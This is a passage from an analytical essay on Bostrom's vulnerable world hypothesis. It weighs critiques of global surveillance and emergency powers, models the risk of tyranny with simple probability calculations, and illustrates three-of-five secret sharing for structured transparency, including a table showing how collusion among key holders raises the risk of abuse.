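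In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, nobody outside it would be left to help. Bostrom concedes much the same in his own paper, writing that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, since the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

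A simple calculation shows why reversibility matters. Suppose tyrants have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of taking over any free government. If outside pressure and internal revolt remove tyrannies after 50 years on average, a country will spend about 20 per cent of its time under one in the long run. If nothing can remove them, a world authority has a 39 per cent chance of falling to tyrants within a century and a 92 per cent chance within five.

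*The Time of Perils* (2025) presents a more hopeful view. It argues from theories of international relations that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under a "world system of governance", and that this would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The system it describes consists of institutions and norms that settle disputes and build trust between great powers. Such a system could exist without an authority that watches everybody, so it might avoid much of the danger Caplan describes.

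### Objections to emergency reasoning

Other critics warn that almost any measure can seem proportionate to people who believe that humanity's survival is at stake. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to claim emergency powers and then keep them. They cite the fall of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany, and the American Patriot Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war also led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

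They add that governments, armies and technology companies create many of the worst dangers and also control the surveillance, which is the same problem that state programmes raise. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for how severe the disasters were. That is suggestive, but countries that grant such powers may differ in other ways. They also say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorism in the United States. This is much truer of the collection of Americans' telephone records than of the targeted interception of foreigners.

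In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine who gets to speak for humanity. In security politics, someone justifies exceptional measures by declaring that something valued faces a threat to its existence. If that thing is a nation, people know roughly whose government is speaking, but if it is humanity, powerful states may present their own interests as everybody's, and a "global security elite" may end up controlling the measures. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only the possibility of future harm. An emergency based on a threat can end when the enemy surrenders, but the risk of a dangerous invention has no obvious end date.

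Neither pair of critics shows that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. If five people could kill billions, somebody would still have to stop them. Cremer and Kemp would rather halt dangerous technologies, but a ban also needs monitoring, and a state can refuse to join it. They also want citizens' assemblies to approve policies that claim to reduce such risks. They expect ordinary people to reject extreme measures, while Bostrom expects the public to demand them after the loss of a few cities. Both may be right at different times, which is a good reason to consult people before a crisis.

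The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who with Bostrom edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom. In a note to *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he points out that Bostrom's measures grow with the size of the threat, so a mild danger would not justify a panopticon. That defends the logic of Bostrom's paper, but it would not restrain a government that exaggerated the threat.

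### Ćirković's alternatives

Ćirković makes two proposals that need no global police, one of which is to look into Bostrom's urn before drawing from it. Researchers would map possible technologies and how each depends on others, much as the "tech tree" in a strategy game shows which inventions lead to which. Governments could then avoid lines of research that lead to a black ball. He compares this mapping to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. Engineers already make smaller maps, for instance by combining expert surveys, patent records and statistical models to forecast aerospace technology.

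However, nobody has seen a black ball, whereas a mechanic has seen many broken cars. Ćirković thinks the complexity is manageable and puts the burden of proof on sceptics. More seriously, a good map would show attackers where to look, so the people who make it would have to keep the most useful parts secret.

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he suggests radicalises a significant part of it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. He therefore fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes society more totalitarian, more people want to destroy society as a result, and governments respond with more surveillance.

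The vicious circle is plausible, although a novel is weak evidence for it and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. It matters most where surveillance has gaps. In the earlier case, governments watch 95 per cent of humanity and a tenth of the attackers they watch move elsewhere. If resentment doubles the number of attackers in the watched countries, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 70 to 86 per cent. If surveillance covers everyone and misses 1 per cent of attackers, doubling the number of attackers raises the chance from 8 to 15 per cent.

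### Narrow, temporary or prepared in advance

Defenders of stronger monitoring can reply that the authority could have narrower powers than a world government in the usual sense. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle potentially devastating disputes between states. The authority would have no say over taxes, religion or farm policy. One reader of Tabarrok's essay added that the powers might cover only certain activities, and only during an unusually dangerous period. The reader also pointed out that when Bostrom calls a solution "trivial" under effective global governance, he does not claim that governments would be sure to adopt it.

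Tabarrok still thinks a panopticon would probably do more harm than good, and certainly would if nobody found new ways to constrain state power. The danger depends partly on the equipment. A DNA company's screening software is designed for a narrow purpose and could hardly be used to find an opposition newspaper, whereas cameras around everybody's necks could be used that way if their operators broke the rules.

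Time limits have a mixed record. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent the following year. Others lapsed in 2020, and Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. The limits that worked did so because an elected legislature could refuse to renew the powers. A temporary world authority would need a body that could shut it down over its objections.

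Bostrom's hope that a careful system would forestall one hurried through in a panic depends on how likely the panic is. Let c be the chance that a crisis will ever cause such a panic, x the chance that the hurried system leads to tyranny, and y the same chance for the careful one. Building early reduces the risk of tyranny only if

y < cx.

If c is 20 per cent and x is 50 per cent, the careful system must have less than a 10 per cent chance of leading to tyranny. It has to be much safer than the hurried one because it will certainly exist, whereas the panic may never come. If the careful system was worldwide, its tyranny could also be worse, because nobody would be outside it to oppose it. In a panic, governments would probably build separate national systems, and people abroad could still oppose the worst of them.

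### Three keys out of five

Bostrom's most practical safeguard is "structured transparency". *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains that this means deciding in advance who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and letting officials see only what they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to making a system effective yet "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but leaves open how likely that is in practice.

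Suppose every freedom tag encrypts its recordings, and opening one takes the consent of three of five states, say Brazil, Ghana, India, Japan and Norway. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Let the key be 7. A computer chooses two random numbers, here 3 and 2, to make the curve

y = 7 + 3x + 2x².

It gives each state one point on the curve. For x = 1 to 5, the values of y are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three states can work out the curve and so the key. For example, Brazil, Ghana and India can calculate

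3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Two states cannot work out the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that passes through both their points. Real systems use much longer keys and a type of arithmetic that gives two states no information about the key.

Suppose software flags the workshop in State C. An officer sees only an alert that the work looks like growing a pathogen, and asks to view ten minutes of the recording. If three states agree, they combine their shares of the key inside a sealed computer, which shows her those ten minutes with the faces blurred and then erases the key. All five states receive a record of the request. Each recording needs its own key. Otherwise, three states that had opened one recording could open all the rest.

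*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the general problem into parts that fit this example. The system has to hide the other recordings, stop the officer from inferring more than she should from what she sees, and prove that the clip is genuine. It also needs rules about who may change the arrangement.

If the software flagged each person once a month, and one alert in a million led to a request, the five states would receive 8,200 requests a month, or about 11 an hour. At that rate, they would be tempted to let software approve the requests, which could make their consent a formality.

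Collusion is the most obvious danger. Suppose each independent state wrongly approves 10 per cent of abusive requests, and approves 90 per cent of genuine ones in time, without regard to what the others do:

| The five states | Abusive requests approved | Genuine requests approved in time |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Two always approve | 27% | 99.9% |
| Two always refuse | 0.1% | 73% |
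| Three always approve | 100% | 100% |

Two obedient allies are therefore enough to make abuse about thirty times more likely. Choosing rivals as key holders would make collusion harder, but rivals might also try to hurt each other by blocking a genuine request.

The scheme works well against some kinds of seizure. An invader who captures Norway's share learns nothing, even after also capturing Japan's. The states can also replace all their shares every week, so that a thief cannot combine old ones with new ones. But if State C's government seizes the factory that makes the tags, or the computers that update their software, it can copy the pictures before the tags encrypt them and so needs no key. Tamper-resistant chips and foreign inspectors would make this harder, but the five keys protect stored recordings much better than they protect people from whoever controls the cameras.

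A key holder acting alone is a less serious threat, because it can neither open a recording nor block a request, and the other four can carry on if it destroys its share. But a powerful state could gain control of three shares by threatening two other key holders with sanctions or war. A secret vote would help, because the threatened states could refuse and blame somebody else, but it would also prevent their own citizens from holding them to account. An authority that could force every state to obey could also force three of them to give up their shares, so the safeguard works only while at least three key holders can safely refuse.
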